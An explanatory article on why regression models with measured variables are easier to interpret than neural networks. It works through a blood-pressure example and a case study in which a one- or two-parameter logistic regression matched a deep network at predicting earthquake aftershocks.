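# Why simple statistical models with measured variables are easier to interpret than neural networks

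## The two kinds of model and what it means to interpret one

A statistical model is a formula that uses known quantities to predict an unknown one. A clinic, for example, might predict a patient's blood pressure from age and weight. An analyst chooses the form of the formula, and a fitting procedure then sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions for past cases are close to the recorded outcomes. Regression models, which are among the oldest statistical models and still standard in medicine and the social sciences, use a short formula in which each known quantity has its own parameter. Neural networks, the models behind chatbots and image recognition, compute many intermediate quantities to make a prediction, and large ones have billions of parameters.

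Researchers commonly call regression models interpretable and neural networks black boxes, for two reasons. First, a typical regression is small enough for a person to understand as a whole. Second, its variables, such as age in years, already have a meaning because someone measured them, and fitting the model doesn't change that meaning. Training creates the intermediate quantities of a neural network, and nobody names them. Because small models usually have named variables and large networks usually don't, it is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to the other.

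### The two equations

Suppose a clinic has recorded three things about each of $n$ patients: age in years ($x_1$), weight in kilograms ($x_2$) and blood pressure ($y$). Age and weight are measured variables, meaning that the way someone recorded them fixes what they refer to, before any model exists. They are also the inputs, the values that the analyst gives to the model. A linear regression predicts blood pressure as

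$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 .$$

The symbol $\hat{y}$ stands for the prediction. The model has three parameters. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the prediction when both inputs are zero, the coefficient $\beta_1$ multiplies age, and the coefficient $\beta_2$ multiplies weight.

To fit the model, the analyst finds the three parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors, $S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$. $S$ has the shape of a bowl when plotted against the parameters. At the bottom of the bowl, the slope of $S$ with respect to each parameter is zero, which gives three linear equations in three unknowns that can be solved by hand. The equations have exactly one solution provided that neither input is constant and neither is an exact linear function of the other, so two analysts who fit the same formula to the same data get the same three numbers.

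A neural network with one hidden layer takes the same two inputs and predicts

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \, [\, w_{j1} x_1 + w_{j2} x_2 + b_j \,]_+ .$$

The sum has $k$ terms, one for each hidden unit. Hidden unit $j$ multiplies age by a weight $w_{j1}$ and body weight by a weight $w_{j2}$, then adds a constant $b_j$, its bias. The brackets $[z]_+$ mean "$z$ if $z$ is positive, otherwise zero", an operation called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The result is the unit's activation. The sign $a_j$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, determines whether the activation raises or lowers the prediction. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) uses this form. Limiting $a_j$ to a sign doesn't change which functions the formula can represent, because any other size can be multiplied into the weights and the bias. With three hidden units, the formula has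 twelve parameters.

The brackets distinguish this equation from the regression. Each hidden unit divides the plane of ages and weights along a straight line, and its activation is zero on one side and grows steadily on the other. Three such lines can divide the plane into as many as seven regions. Within each region the prediction is a linear formula, whose slope for age is the sum of $a_j w_{j1}$ over the units that are positive there. This small network can therefore have seven slopes for age, while the regression has only one.

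A neural network is also harder to fit. The analyst can minimise the same $S$, but it now has many local minima, and no set of linear equations gives the lowest one. Practitioners start from random parameters and repeatedly make the small change that reduces the error fastest, thousands of times, usually computing it on small random batches of the data. Froese and Hertrich proved that finding the best possible fit is NP-hard even with two inputs, if the number of hidden units may grow. No known method solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An exact method exists for a fixed number of units, but with two inputs and three units its worst-case running time grows with the sixth power of the number of patients, which means more than $10^{18}$ steps for a thousand patients. These results concern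 exact optima on the worst possible data. Practitioners accept a fit that is good enough, and a network with at least as many hidden units as data points can match every point exactly.

### Three senses of transparency

"Interpretable" had no agreed technical meaning when Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated several ideas that researchers had been using the word for. He distinguished transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a prediction after the model has been trained. He also distinguished three senses of transparency, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of readable models, still uses to classify its candidates.

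Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. The two-input regression takes two multiplications and two additions. The network with three hidden units takes seventeen such steps, counting comparisons with zero, so it is simulatable too. But according to *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), a network with a few dozen units can already have far too many parameters and connections for a person to step through easily. What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, but Lipton points out that human patience varies by a few orders of magnitude at most, while model size varies by far more.

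In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could work out a model's output themselves. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and reported a full attempt. Each participant worked through a tiny neural network, a logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) and a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the inputs), using worksheets that required only arithmetic. 592 people got the right answer for the regression and 556 for the network, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks in which to redo it. This time 579 were right about the regression and 499 about the network, which is statistically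 indistinguishable from coin-tossing. Participants did best on the decision tree, with 717 right before the change and 719 after it.

The equations suggest why the small change caused the problem. In a regression, the reader multiplies the change by one coefficient and adds the result. In a network, the reader has to check whether the change has pushed any hidden unit across its line, and if it has, the old slopes no longer apply. The experiment used synthetic data and labeled the inputs $a$ to $e$ for every model, so nobody could benefit from familiar variable names. The regression's advantage therefore came from the form or the length of the calculation, but the two effects can't be separated because the networks always took more operations than the regressions did.

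Decomposability requires that each part of a model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, have its own intuitive explanation. In the regression, $\beta_1$ expresses how strongly blood pressure is associated with age, in units of pressure per year, although Lipton warns that such numbers can shift when the analyst adds or drops other inputs. The network has the same named inputs and output, but the hidden units between them are harder to explain. Suppose training produces a hidden unit with the activation $[0.6 \times \text{age} - 0.2 \times \text{weight} - 10]_+$. For a patient of 50 who weighs 80 kilograms it equals 4, and for a patient of 30 with the same weight it equals 0. A reader can make up a description of the unit, perhaps "old for one's weight", but nothing in the data or the fitting confirms it. If the unit had a thousand inputs, the reader may not be able to come up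 with any description.

A model can be decomposable and still too long for a person to simulate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives the example of models that add up a separate fitted curve for each input. Nobody would evaluate dozens of these curves by hand, but a reader can plot and study each one separately.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. For linear regression, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that fitting reaches a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. For deep networks, which have several hidden layers, Lipton saw no comparable guarantee that the usual procedures would work on a new problem. The philosopher Anders Søgaard argues in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that even a network with two parameters remains opaque in this respect, because each parameter's final value depends on hundreds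 or thousands of training cases and on the random order in which the procedure used them. Algorithmic transparency does not depend on what the variables mean, since least squares has one solution even on columns of meaningless numbers.

### Structure and content

Being able to run a model therefore gives a fairly limited understanding of it. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) defines a user as able to predict a model when translating the inputs into the user's own terms and reasoning from there always gives the same result as running the model and translating its output. The paper calls this ability "essential (but not enough)". Checking it case by case is infeasible for all but the smallest models, since an image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels already has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$. A user may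 also predict a model correctly without knowing how it works inside. The paper therefore adds further conditions, including that the model's variables mean the same as the user's, so that "red" in the model refers to what a person calls red. Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that these conditions are sufficient.

The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They reserve "interpretability" for a model's structure, meaning how its inputs and parameters produce its output. They use "explainability" for its scientific content, meaning whether someone who understands the parts can connect them to existing knowledge of the subject. Structure does not depend on the subject, so Newton's law of gravity is as easy to follow with the gravitational constant set to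 1 as with its true value. Connecting the parts to existing knowledge depends entirely on the subject, and it comes later because someone must first identify the parts.

Even when people write a model by hand, they can know what each parameter does without knowing why the formula works. Cosmologists use simple formulas to describe how density falls off from the centre of a dark-matter halo, the mass of unseen matter around a galaxy. They calibrate the parameters to simulations and know exactly what each one does to the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

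A physician can understand both the structure and the content of the blood pressure regression. The structure is visible in one line, and the physician can compare the coefficient for age with what is known about ageing arteries. In the network with three hidden units, the physician can still work out the structure with some arithmetic, but not the content, because no physician has prior knowledge about $[0.6 \times \text{age} - 0.2 \times \text{weight} - 10]_+$. In a deep network, even the structure is too complex to follow, at least for practical purposes. Gambhir and colleagues compare it to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output nobody can work out just by reading the code.

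### Size and naming as separate causes

In AI safety, the comparison predates the present generation of neural networks. Luke Muehlhauser surveyed it in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He described one common view, without claiming that it was the field's consensus. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and inspecting it allows further checks, but many of the most capable methods are among the least transparent. He classed linear models and decision trees as among the more transparent methods and neural networks as among the least, because a network's behaviour, in a phrase he quotes from an earlier author, is "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer".

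Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by probabilities, had a reputation for being clearer than neural networks. Muehlhauser accepted this only up to a point, noting in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network. He is right, but his example changes both the size of the network and whether its nodes match human concepts. He returned to size in his open questions, asking whether a comparison between 200 logical rules and 200 nodes would still hold at 100,000 of each.

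Varying size and naming independently gives four cases.

| | Variables with a known meaning | Variables that nobody named |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Regression on a few measurements. A person can run it by hand and say what each coefficient refers to. | Regression on two or three principal components. A person can run it by hand, but what a component stands for is an open question. |
| **Large** | Regression on 10,000 measured inputs. A person can look up any single coefficient but cannot take in the whole. | Deep neural network. A person cannot run it by hand, and what its hidden units stand for is unknown without further research. |

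Principal component analysis replaces measured variables, such as twenty blood tests per patient, with new variables that are each a weighted sum of all the originals. The new variables are uncorrelated, and the method ranks them by how much of the variation between patients each one captures. Gambhir and colleagues call the technique inherently interpretable, and in their sense it is, because a weighted sum has a simple structure. But it is harder to say what a component means medically, because a mix of sodium, cholesterol and eighteen other test results is not a quantity that medical textbooks describe.

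A regression on components can be rewritten as a regression on the original blood tests. Suppose the regression is $\hat{y} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the first two components and $v_{1i}$ and $v_{2i}$ are the weights they give to test $i$. Substituting the sums for $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives test $i$ the coefficient $\gamma_1 v_{1i} + \gamma_2 v_{2i}$. This removes the unnamed variables but leaves twenty coefficients to interpret instead of two. In a neural network, the same substitution holds only inside one region because of the brackets, and the next region has different coefficients.

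A large regression with named inputs can be hard to interpret because it has so many of them. At ten seconds per multiplication, working out one prediction from 10,000 inputs by hand would take about 28 hours. Because the terms add up, a reader could go through them one at a time instead of doing the whole calculation. Søgaard considers this approach using a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For a short review, "these four words outweigh these two" is a fair explanation. As reviews get longer, the two lists grow until no reader can hold them in mind, and often no shorter list would justify the result.

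Søgaard goes further and argues that size is a sufficient cause of this kind of opacity, while unnamed variables are not. His test is to add the property in question to a transparent model and see whether the model becomes opaque. He argues that a small decision tree stays clear when one of its questions is about mass, which is a compound of volume and density. But physics named mass long ago, so the example does not test an unnamed variable. His clustering examples are better, because the categories these methods produce don't correspond directly to anything in the world, yet people traditionally class the methods as transparent. The argument still relies on that convention, and on defining opacity only by whether experts can say why an input leads to an output. That definition concerns a model's structure, so a small model with unnamed parts can count as transparent even if a physician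 learns nothing about blood pressure from it.

The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* takes the opposite position. It starts with a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and replaces the words with random strings. The mathematics is unchanged, but the diagram no longer looks interpretable. On this view, the diagram looked interpretable only because of its labels, and interpretability means linking a model's internal symbols to things in the world. One commenter thought the title too strong, arguing that five unlabelled parameters are plainly easier to decipher than five thousand, although the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters.

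Much of this dispute comes from the two sides addressing different questions. Søgaard asks whether a person can follow the calculation, which depends on the model's size. The forum post is about what the parts refer to, which names can tell us if they are accurate. According to the post, a programmer can write "tree" on an internal node without any assurance that the node tracks trees. That worry applies to any variable that the fitting procedure created, in a Bayesian network as much as in a neural one. It applies much less to a measured variable, whose label records how the number was obtained. If a column headed "age" contains weights, a clerk can find the error by checking it against dates of birth, without examining the model.

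## How a regression formula is read

Suppose that fitting the clinic's regression gives

$$\hat{y} = 90 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 ,$$

with blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), age $x_1$ in years and weight $x_2$ in kilograms. The numbers are invented. For a patient of 50 who weighs 80 kilograms, the prediction is $90 + 25 + 24 = 139$. For a patient of 51 with the same weight, it is 139.5. The difference of 0.5 is the coefficient for age, and it is the same for any two patients who weigh the same and are one year apart.

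A coefficient is the change in the prediction when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. It compares the predictions for two different patients, so the formula alone can't show whether losing 10 kilograms would cause one patient's blood pressure to fall by 3 mmHg.

### Units, standard errors and the single solution

Every coefficient has a unit, here mmHg per year and mmHg per kilogram. If the clinic recorded weight in grams, the coefficient would be 0.0003 instead of 0.3 and every prediction would stay the same. The size of a coefficient is therefore a poor guide to which input matters more. Multiplying each coefficient by a typical difference between patients gives a fairer comparison. If ages typically differ by 15 years and weights by 20 kilograms, age accounts for differences of about 7.5 mmHg and weight for about 6.

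The intercept of 90 is the prediction for a patient whose age and weight are both zero. No such patient exists, so the intercept only sets the overall level of the predictions. If an analyst subtracts 50 from every age and 80 from every weight before fitting, the two coefficients stay the same and the intercept becomes 139, which is the prediction for a patient of age 50 and weight 80.

The clinic would get a slightly different coefficient from a different group of patients. The standard error estimates how large that variation typically is. For the age coefficient it is

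$$\mathrm{SE}(\beta_1) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{i1} - \bar{x}_1)^2 \,(1 - R_1^2)}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of a residual, which is the observed blood pressure minus the predicted one, and $\bar{x}_1$ is the average age. $R_1^2$ is the share of the variation in age that a linear formula could predict from the other inputs. The formula assumes that the residuals are independent of each other and equally spread at all ages and weights. With 100 patients, residuals of about 12 mmHg, ages that vary by about 15 years around their average and no relation between age and weight, the standard error is $12 / \sqrt{100 \times 15^2} = 0.08$. A common way to state the uncertainty is an interval of two standard errors on each side of the coefficient, here from 0.34 to 0.66. With four times as many patients, the interval would be half as wide.

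The term $1 - R_1^2$ connects the standard error to the uniqueness of the solution. If weight predicted 75% of the variation in age instead of none, the standard error would double. If weight predicted all of the variation, the denominator would be zero and the data could not determine the coefficient.

If a regression includes weight twice, once in kilograms and once in pounds, its coefficients are not uniquely determined. The effect of 0.3 mmHg per kilogram could be assigned entirely to the kilogram column, or entirely to the pound column as about 0.136 per pound. The kilogram coefficient could also be 10.3, offset by a pound coefficient of about −4.5. All of these formulas make the same predictions, so the data cannot be used to choose between them.

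When no input duplicates the others in this way, a short argument shows why least squares has only one solution. Take the best-fitting parameters and change them by any amounts $\delta_0$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The sum of squared errors becomes

$$S = S_{\min} + \sum_i (\delta_0 + \delta_1 x_{i1} + \delta_2 x_{i2})^2 ,$$

because the remaining terms cancel at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero. The added sum can't be negative. It is zero only if $\delta_0 + \delta_1 x_{i1} + \delta_2 x_{i2}$ is zero for every patient, which means that one input is constant or is an exact combination of the others. Otherwise, every other choice of parameters fits worse.

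### Four properties of linear models

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) asked why people find regression formulas easy to understand. He considered only how people grasp the function a model computes, not whether the model describes the world correctly. He listed four properties of linear models.

With two inputs, such as age and weight, the predictions lie on a tilted plane. With more inputs nobody can draw the whole plane, but Räz finds it implausible that this alone would make a model fully uninterpretable.

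Each parameter also has an intuitive meaning, which is how strongly its input affects the prediction. The model is additive, so a reader can calculate the 25 mmHg from age and the 24 mmHg from weight independently. The same change in an input always has the same effect, so one more year of age adds 0.5 mmHg whether the person is 30 or 80.

These properties overlap. Räz points out that only linear models have the same effect everywhere, and any function with constant slopes is also a plane and additive. Someone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves everywhere. Three predictions are enough to recover the clinic's whole formula: one for any patient, one for a patient a year older and one for a patient a kilogram heavier. For the network with three hidden units, the same predictions would at best give the formula for one of up to seven regions. They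 would reveal even less about a decision tree, whose prediction in one region is unrelated to its prediction in the next.

The model is easiest to grasp because each one-unit increase in an input has the same effect, but this is also the property least likely to be true of real patients. An extra year of age may well matter more at 70 than at 20. Räz's account doesn't cover this problem, because he separates understanding *of* a model from understanding the world *with* it. Lipton warns that coefficients shift with the choice of inputs, and Räz agrees that this is a real problem for understanding the world with a model. He also accepts Lipton's point that a linear model gets harder to grasp as inputs are added, but replies that this is true of every kind of model.

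### Logistic regression and the generalised additive model

A linear formula is unsuitable for predicting a probability, because it can give values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression applies the formula to the logarithm of the odds instead. The odds are the probability $p$ of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The model is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 .$$

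Log-odds can take any value, and all four of Räz's properties hold for them. Adding one unit to $x_1$ adds $\beta_1$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$. If $\beta_1$ is 0.7, for example, each added unit roughly doubles the odds, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$.

In a logistic regression, an input's effect on the probability depends on the patient's other inputs, even though its effect on the log-odds doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, one of 50% to about 67% and one of 90% to about 95%. A reader who wants to know what a coefficient means in percentage points therefore has to choose a starting probability first.

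The generalised additive model relaxes linearity in a different way. It replaces each coefficient with a curve:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) .$$

The curve for age might be nearly flat up to 40 and then steepen. The analyst can also keep some terms as straight lines. A common fitting procedure, backfitting, adjusts one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through all the inputs until the curves stop changing.

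This model is still additive, but its predictions no longer form a plane and an input's effect is no longer constant. If two patients aged 60 and 61 differ only in age, the difference between their predictions depends on the shape of the age curve between those ages, and is the same at any weight. According to Räz, this is why people can still interpret the model, one curve at a time. However, they can no longer summarise an input's effect in a single number.

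### A network that predicts aftershocks

Earthquake research allows an unusually direct comparison between a large network and a short formula. Aftershocks are earthquakes that follow a larger one, the mainshock, in the same area. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur.

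The data came from 199 published reconstructions of how faults slipped in 118 mainshocks. Cells measuring 5 kilometres on each side covered the rock around each fault, up to 100 kilometres away horizontally and 50 kilometres deep. A cell was positive if it contained at least one aftershock between one second and one year after the mainshock. The network's output was the probability that a cell was positive.

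Six numbers describe how the mainshock changed the stress (force per unit of area) inside the rock in each cell. The researchers gave the network the absolute values of these numbers and the same values multiplied by −1, for a total of twelve inputs. In a regression, the coefficients would then have no unique values, just as if weight were entered in both kilograms and pounds. This does less harm in a network because nobody reads the network's individual weights.

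The network had six hidden layers of 50 units each. Every unit has one weight for each value that it receives, plus a bias, so the number of parameters is

$$\underbrace{12 \times 50 + 50}_{650} \; + \; \underbrace{5 \times (50 \times 50 + 50)}_{12{,}750} \; + \; \underbrace{50 + 1}_{51} \; = \; 13{,}451 .$$

DeVries and colleagues tested the network on mainshocks held out of training, and it reached an AUC of 0.849. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The most widely used physical criterion, the Coulomb failure stress change, scored 0.583. It combines the change in the stress that pushes a fault to slide with the change in the stress that clamps it shut.

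The researchers then looked for physical quantities that resembled the network's output and found three that each explained more than 98% of the variation in its predictions for an idealised fault: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (a standard engineering measure), and the sum of the six absolute values. Used alone, the first two each had an AUC of about 0.847. With the deepest cells left out, both did slightly better than the network, at 0.838 against 0.833.

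### One neuron instead of 13,451 parameters

In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, the seismologists Mignan and Broccardo (2019) replaced a deep neural network with a logistic regression on the logarithm of one stress quantity. The regression has two parameters, an intercept and a coefficient, and is equivalent to a network with a single unit. Its AUC was 0.85, the same as the original network's when they reproduced it.

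For the shear stress and the von Mises criterion, this result follows from the figures DeVries and colleagues had already published. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cells. A logistic regression with one input and a positive coefficient ranks them exactly as the input does, so its AUC equals the input's AUC.

*Nature* published the final version of the criticism, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, in October 2019 with a reply by Brendan Meade, one of the network's designers. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes Meade as answering that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". The 2018 paper does contain the comparison. But Mignan and Broccardo also pointed out that Meade, DeVries and others had obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from the same stress quantities in 2017, before they trained the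 network. If so, the network confirmed a finding they had already made by ranking single quantities.

Mignan and Broccardo also found that much smaller networks would have been enough. Their later review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, reports the same AUC of 0.85 for a network with one hidden layer of 30 units and for one with two layers of eight. Counted as before, these have 421 and 185 parameters. In *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019), an article for the earthquake news site Temblor, Mignan argues that small networks are enough because the problem never resembled image recognition. The network received each cell as a separate row of twelve numbers, with no information about neighbouring cells. By comparison, the small images of handwritten digits that students use when learning to train networks have 784 inputs, and two hidden layers are enough even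 for those.

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, had raised a different objection. The network scored higher on the test data than on the training data, which is unusual, and he suspected that information from one set had leaked into the other. He reports in his replication notes on GitHub, *aftershocks issues*, that he got similar results from 1,500 rows of data, where the original had used 4.7 million. According to Synced, DeVries and Meade told *Nature* that his concerns had no scientific basis, and the journal declined to publish a correction. Leakage would cast doubt on the value of 0.85, but it would matter less for the comparison, because Mignan and Broccardo used the same data and accuracy measures.

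### Reading the distance and slip formula

Mignan and Broccardo then dropped stress altogether. Their second regression has two inputs: the shortest distance $r$ from the cell to the part of the fault that broke, and the average slip $d$, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other. Both are in metres. The formula is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = 10.18 - 2.32 \log_{10} r + 1.16 \log_{10} d ,$$

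and its AUC is 0.86. The difference from 0.85 is too small to count as an improvement without an estimate of its uncertainty, which they don't give. The test set contains only 57 slip reconstructions, and the AUC varies a great deal from one to another.

A reader can work out a prediction by hand. For a cell 10 kilometres from a fault that slipped by one metre, $\log_{10} r$ is 4 and $\log_{10} d$ is 0. The log-odds are $10.18 - 9.28 = 0.90$, the odds are $e^{0.90} \approx 2.46$, and the probability is $2.46 / 3.46 \approx 0.71$.

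The coefficients apply to logarithms, so one unit of distance is a factor of ten. A factor of two is easier to picture. Doubling the distance adds $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$ to $\log_{10} r$, which changes the log-odds by $-2.32 \times 0.301 \approx -0.70$ and multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.70} \approx 0.50$. The odds of an aftershock are therefore half as large at twice the distance from the fault. The cell at 20 kilometres has an aftershock probability of 0.55.

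The same result follows for all distances at once if both sides use natural logarithms. Since $\log_{10} r = \ln r / 2.303$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 26{,}400 \times r^{-1.01} \times d^{\,0.50} .$$

The odds fall with distance $r$ roughly as $1/r$ and rise as the square root of the slip. If a fault slips four times as much, the odds at twice the distance are therefore about the same.

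This step is easy to get wrong. In their review, Mignan and Broccardo write the formula as a power law with the coefficients as exponents. That is correct for natural logarithms, but their published coefficients are for base-ten logarithms. A reader who took 2.32 as the exponent would conclude that the odds fall faster than the inverse square of the distance, when they fall roughly in inverse proportion to the distance.

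Units matter here too, but they affect only the intercept. With distance in kilometres, $\log_{10} r$ is smaller by 3 in every cell, so the intercept drops to $10.18 - 6.96 = 3.22$.

Mignan and Broccardo give uncertainties of ±0.07 for the intercept, ±0.02 for the distance coefficient and ±0.01 for the slip coefficient. If these are ordinary standard errors, they are probably too small. Ordinary standard errors are calculated as if every cell were an independent observation, but all the cells around one fault share the same value of $d$. The slip coefficient is therefore estimated from about 142 different values, one for each reconstruction in the training data, and several of those describe the same earthquake.

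Researchers had long observed that the density of aftershocks falls as a power law with distance from the fault, and a seismologist can compare the formula with that observation. In the terms of Gambhir and colleagues, the formula has both a readable structure and scientific content that connects to existing knowledge.

### Why a probability of 0.71 is far too high

Only 5.4% of the cells to which the formula gives a probability above 0.5 contain an aftershock. If the probabilities were correct, more than half of these cells would contain one. The 5.4% figure is the model's precision. The network has the same precision in Mignan and Broccardo's reproduction, and DeVries and colleagues reported 6%.

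The way the researchers prepared the training data explains this. Only 85,850 of the 4,743,090 training cells, or 1.8%, contained an aftershock. A model that predicted "no aftershock" everywhere would be wrong about only those cells, so researchers often discard most of the cells without aftershocks at random. In this study, the researchers kept about as many cells without aftershocks as with them, so the models learned from data in which about half the cells had aftershocks.

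The full data have about 54 negative cells for each positive one. Keeping only one negative cell in 54 makes the odds of a positive cell 54 times as large at every distance and every amount of slip, because the researchers chose the cells without regard to either. Multiplying all odds by 54 adds $\ln 54 \approx 3.99$ to all log-odds, so the logistic regression's intercept is too high by that amount and its two coefficients don't change.

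Subtracting 3.99 gives a corrected intercept of 6.19. The cell at 10 kilometres now has log-odds of −3.09 and a probability of about 4%, instead of 71%. The lower probability is much more consistent with the observed precision. The original formula gives a probability above 0.5 to every cell within about 24 kilometres of a fault that slipped by one metre. With the corrected intercept, that distance is about 470 metres, which is less than a tenth of the width of a cell.

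This error does not affect the AUC, because adding the same number to all log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged. The error can also occur in the network, whose last step turns a weighted sum plus a bias into a probability in the same way as the regression. Subtracting 3.99 from that bias would correct the error there without changing the other 13,450 parameters.

### Measured slip and computed stress

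Mignan and Broccardo preferred distance and slip to stress because nobody measures the stress change deep underground. Researchers calculate it from the slip, assuming that the rock is uniform, deforms elastically and has a certain stiffness. Errors in these assumptions enter the inputs, and no model can remove them, however many parameters it has.

The slip and the shape of the fault determine how the surrounding rock deforms, and multiplying the deformation by the assumed stiffness gives the stress. A model that takes stress as its input therefore uses quantities derived from deformation to predict aftershocks, which are themselves a form of deformation. Using the distance and slip directly avoids the assumptions needed to calculate stress.

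Using absolute values also matters. A mainshock raises the stress in some directions from the fault and lowers it in others, and the Coulomb criterion predicts few aftershocks where the stress falls. Absolute values remove this difference. According to Mignan and Broccardo, the inputs then mostly reflect the distance from the fault and an overall scale that depends on the slip. That would explain why a model with two inputs does as well as one with twelve. It also fits a result that DeVries and colleagues found surprising, that the network predicted a raised risk within 10 kilometres of the fault in all directions.

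Slip isn't strictly a measured variable either. Mignan and Broccardo took both inputs from the database of fault reconstructions that DeVries and colleagues had used. Seismologists produce these reconstructions by fitting a model of the fault to recorded ground movements, and two teams can publish different reconstructions of the same earthquake. Estimating slip takes fewer assumptions than estimating stress, and its name still describes what it refers to, but it is harder to check than a patient's age.

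The formula also doesn't identify the physical cause. Mignan speculates that the Coulomb criterion might do about as well if researchers assumed that the mainshock releases all the stress that had built up in the region, since the predicted pattern would then surround the fault. A coefficient for distance can't show whether he is right, because any process that weakens with distance would produce one.

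### Whether networks have since beaten the statistical models

Many earlier neural network studies had not made a comparison as strict as this one. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles on earthquake prediction with neural networks and found that nearly all claimed positive results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline.

The established statistical model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand, Japan and elsewhere use it for official forecasts. It predicts how many earthquakes to expect per day, which is a different task from locating a year's aftershocks around one fault. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time $t$ is

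$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_j < t} K_0 \, e^{\alpha (m_j - m_c)} \, (t - t_j + c)^{-p} .$$

The constant $\mu$ is the background rate. Each earlier earthquake $j$, with magnitude $m_j$ and time $t_j$, adds a contribution to it. The smallest magnitude the model includes is $m_c$. In simulations for their review, Mignan and Broccardo set $\alpha$ to 2.04, so an earthquake one magnitude larger triggers $e^{2.04} \approx 7.7$ times as many aftershocks. They set $p$ to 1.08 and $c$ to 0.011 days, so an earthquake's contribution on day ten is about a twelfth of that on day one. The model is additive over past earthquakes, though not linear, so a forecaster can calculate how much of today's risk comes from any one of them.

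Seismologists know that ETAS is wrong in some respects. It can't represent an earthquake that makes later ones less likely, and it usually spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, although they tend to line up along faults. A more flexible model should in principle do better. The Engineer's *Deep learning model boosts earthquake analysis* reported a claim that a network called RECAST outperformed ETAS when trained on about 10,000 or more earthquakes. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) describes the gains of RECAST and a similar network as moderate and notes that neither took location into account.

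They then tested five networks that do use locations, on Californian records from 1971 to 2021. None outperformed ETAS, although the designers of all five had reported good results on earthquake data. An earlier benchmark partly explains the difference. It left out the largest earthquake ever recorded in Japan. It also alternated between training and test periods, so a network could learn from the aftershocks of the earthquakes it was supposed to predict.

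Later results are mixed. The University of Edinburgh's *AI quake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds study shows* describes neural networks from 2025 whose forecasts were of "comparable quality" to those of ETAS. Their advantage was speed. The Independent reported that ETAS could take hours or days on an ordinary computer. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), the model that passes the main test, on unusually high earthquake counts, is ETAS with one extra parameter for how widely the counts vary.

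The clearest gain over ETAS comes from *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave a network the quantities that ETAS calculates, along with the recent history of earthquakes. The network predicted the timing of earthquakes better than either ETAS or a network without those quantities, in an Italian sequence and in five Californian catalogues. It showed no consistent gain in predicting magnitudes, and it didn't predict locations. As of August 2026, purely neural models had not consistently beaten ETAS.

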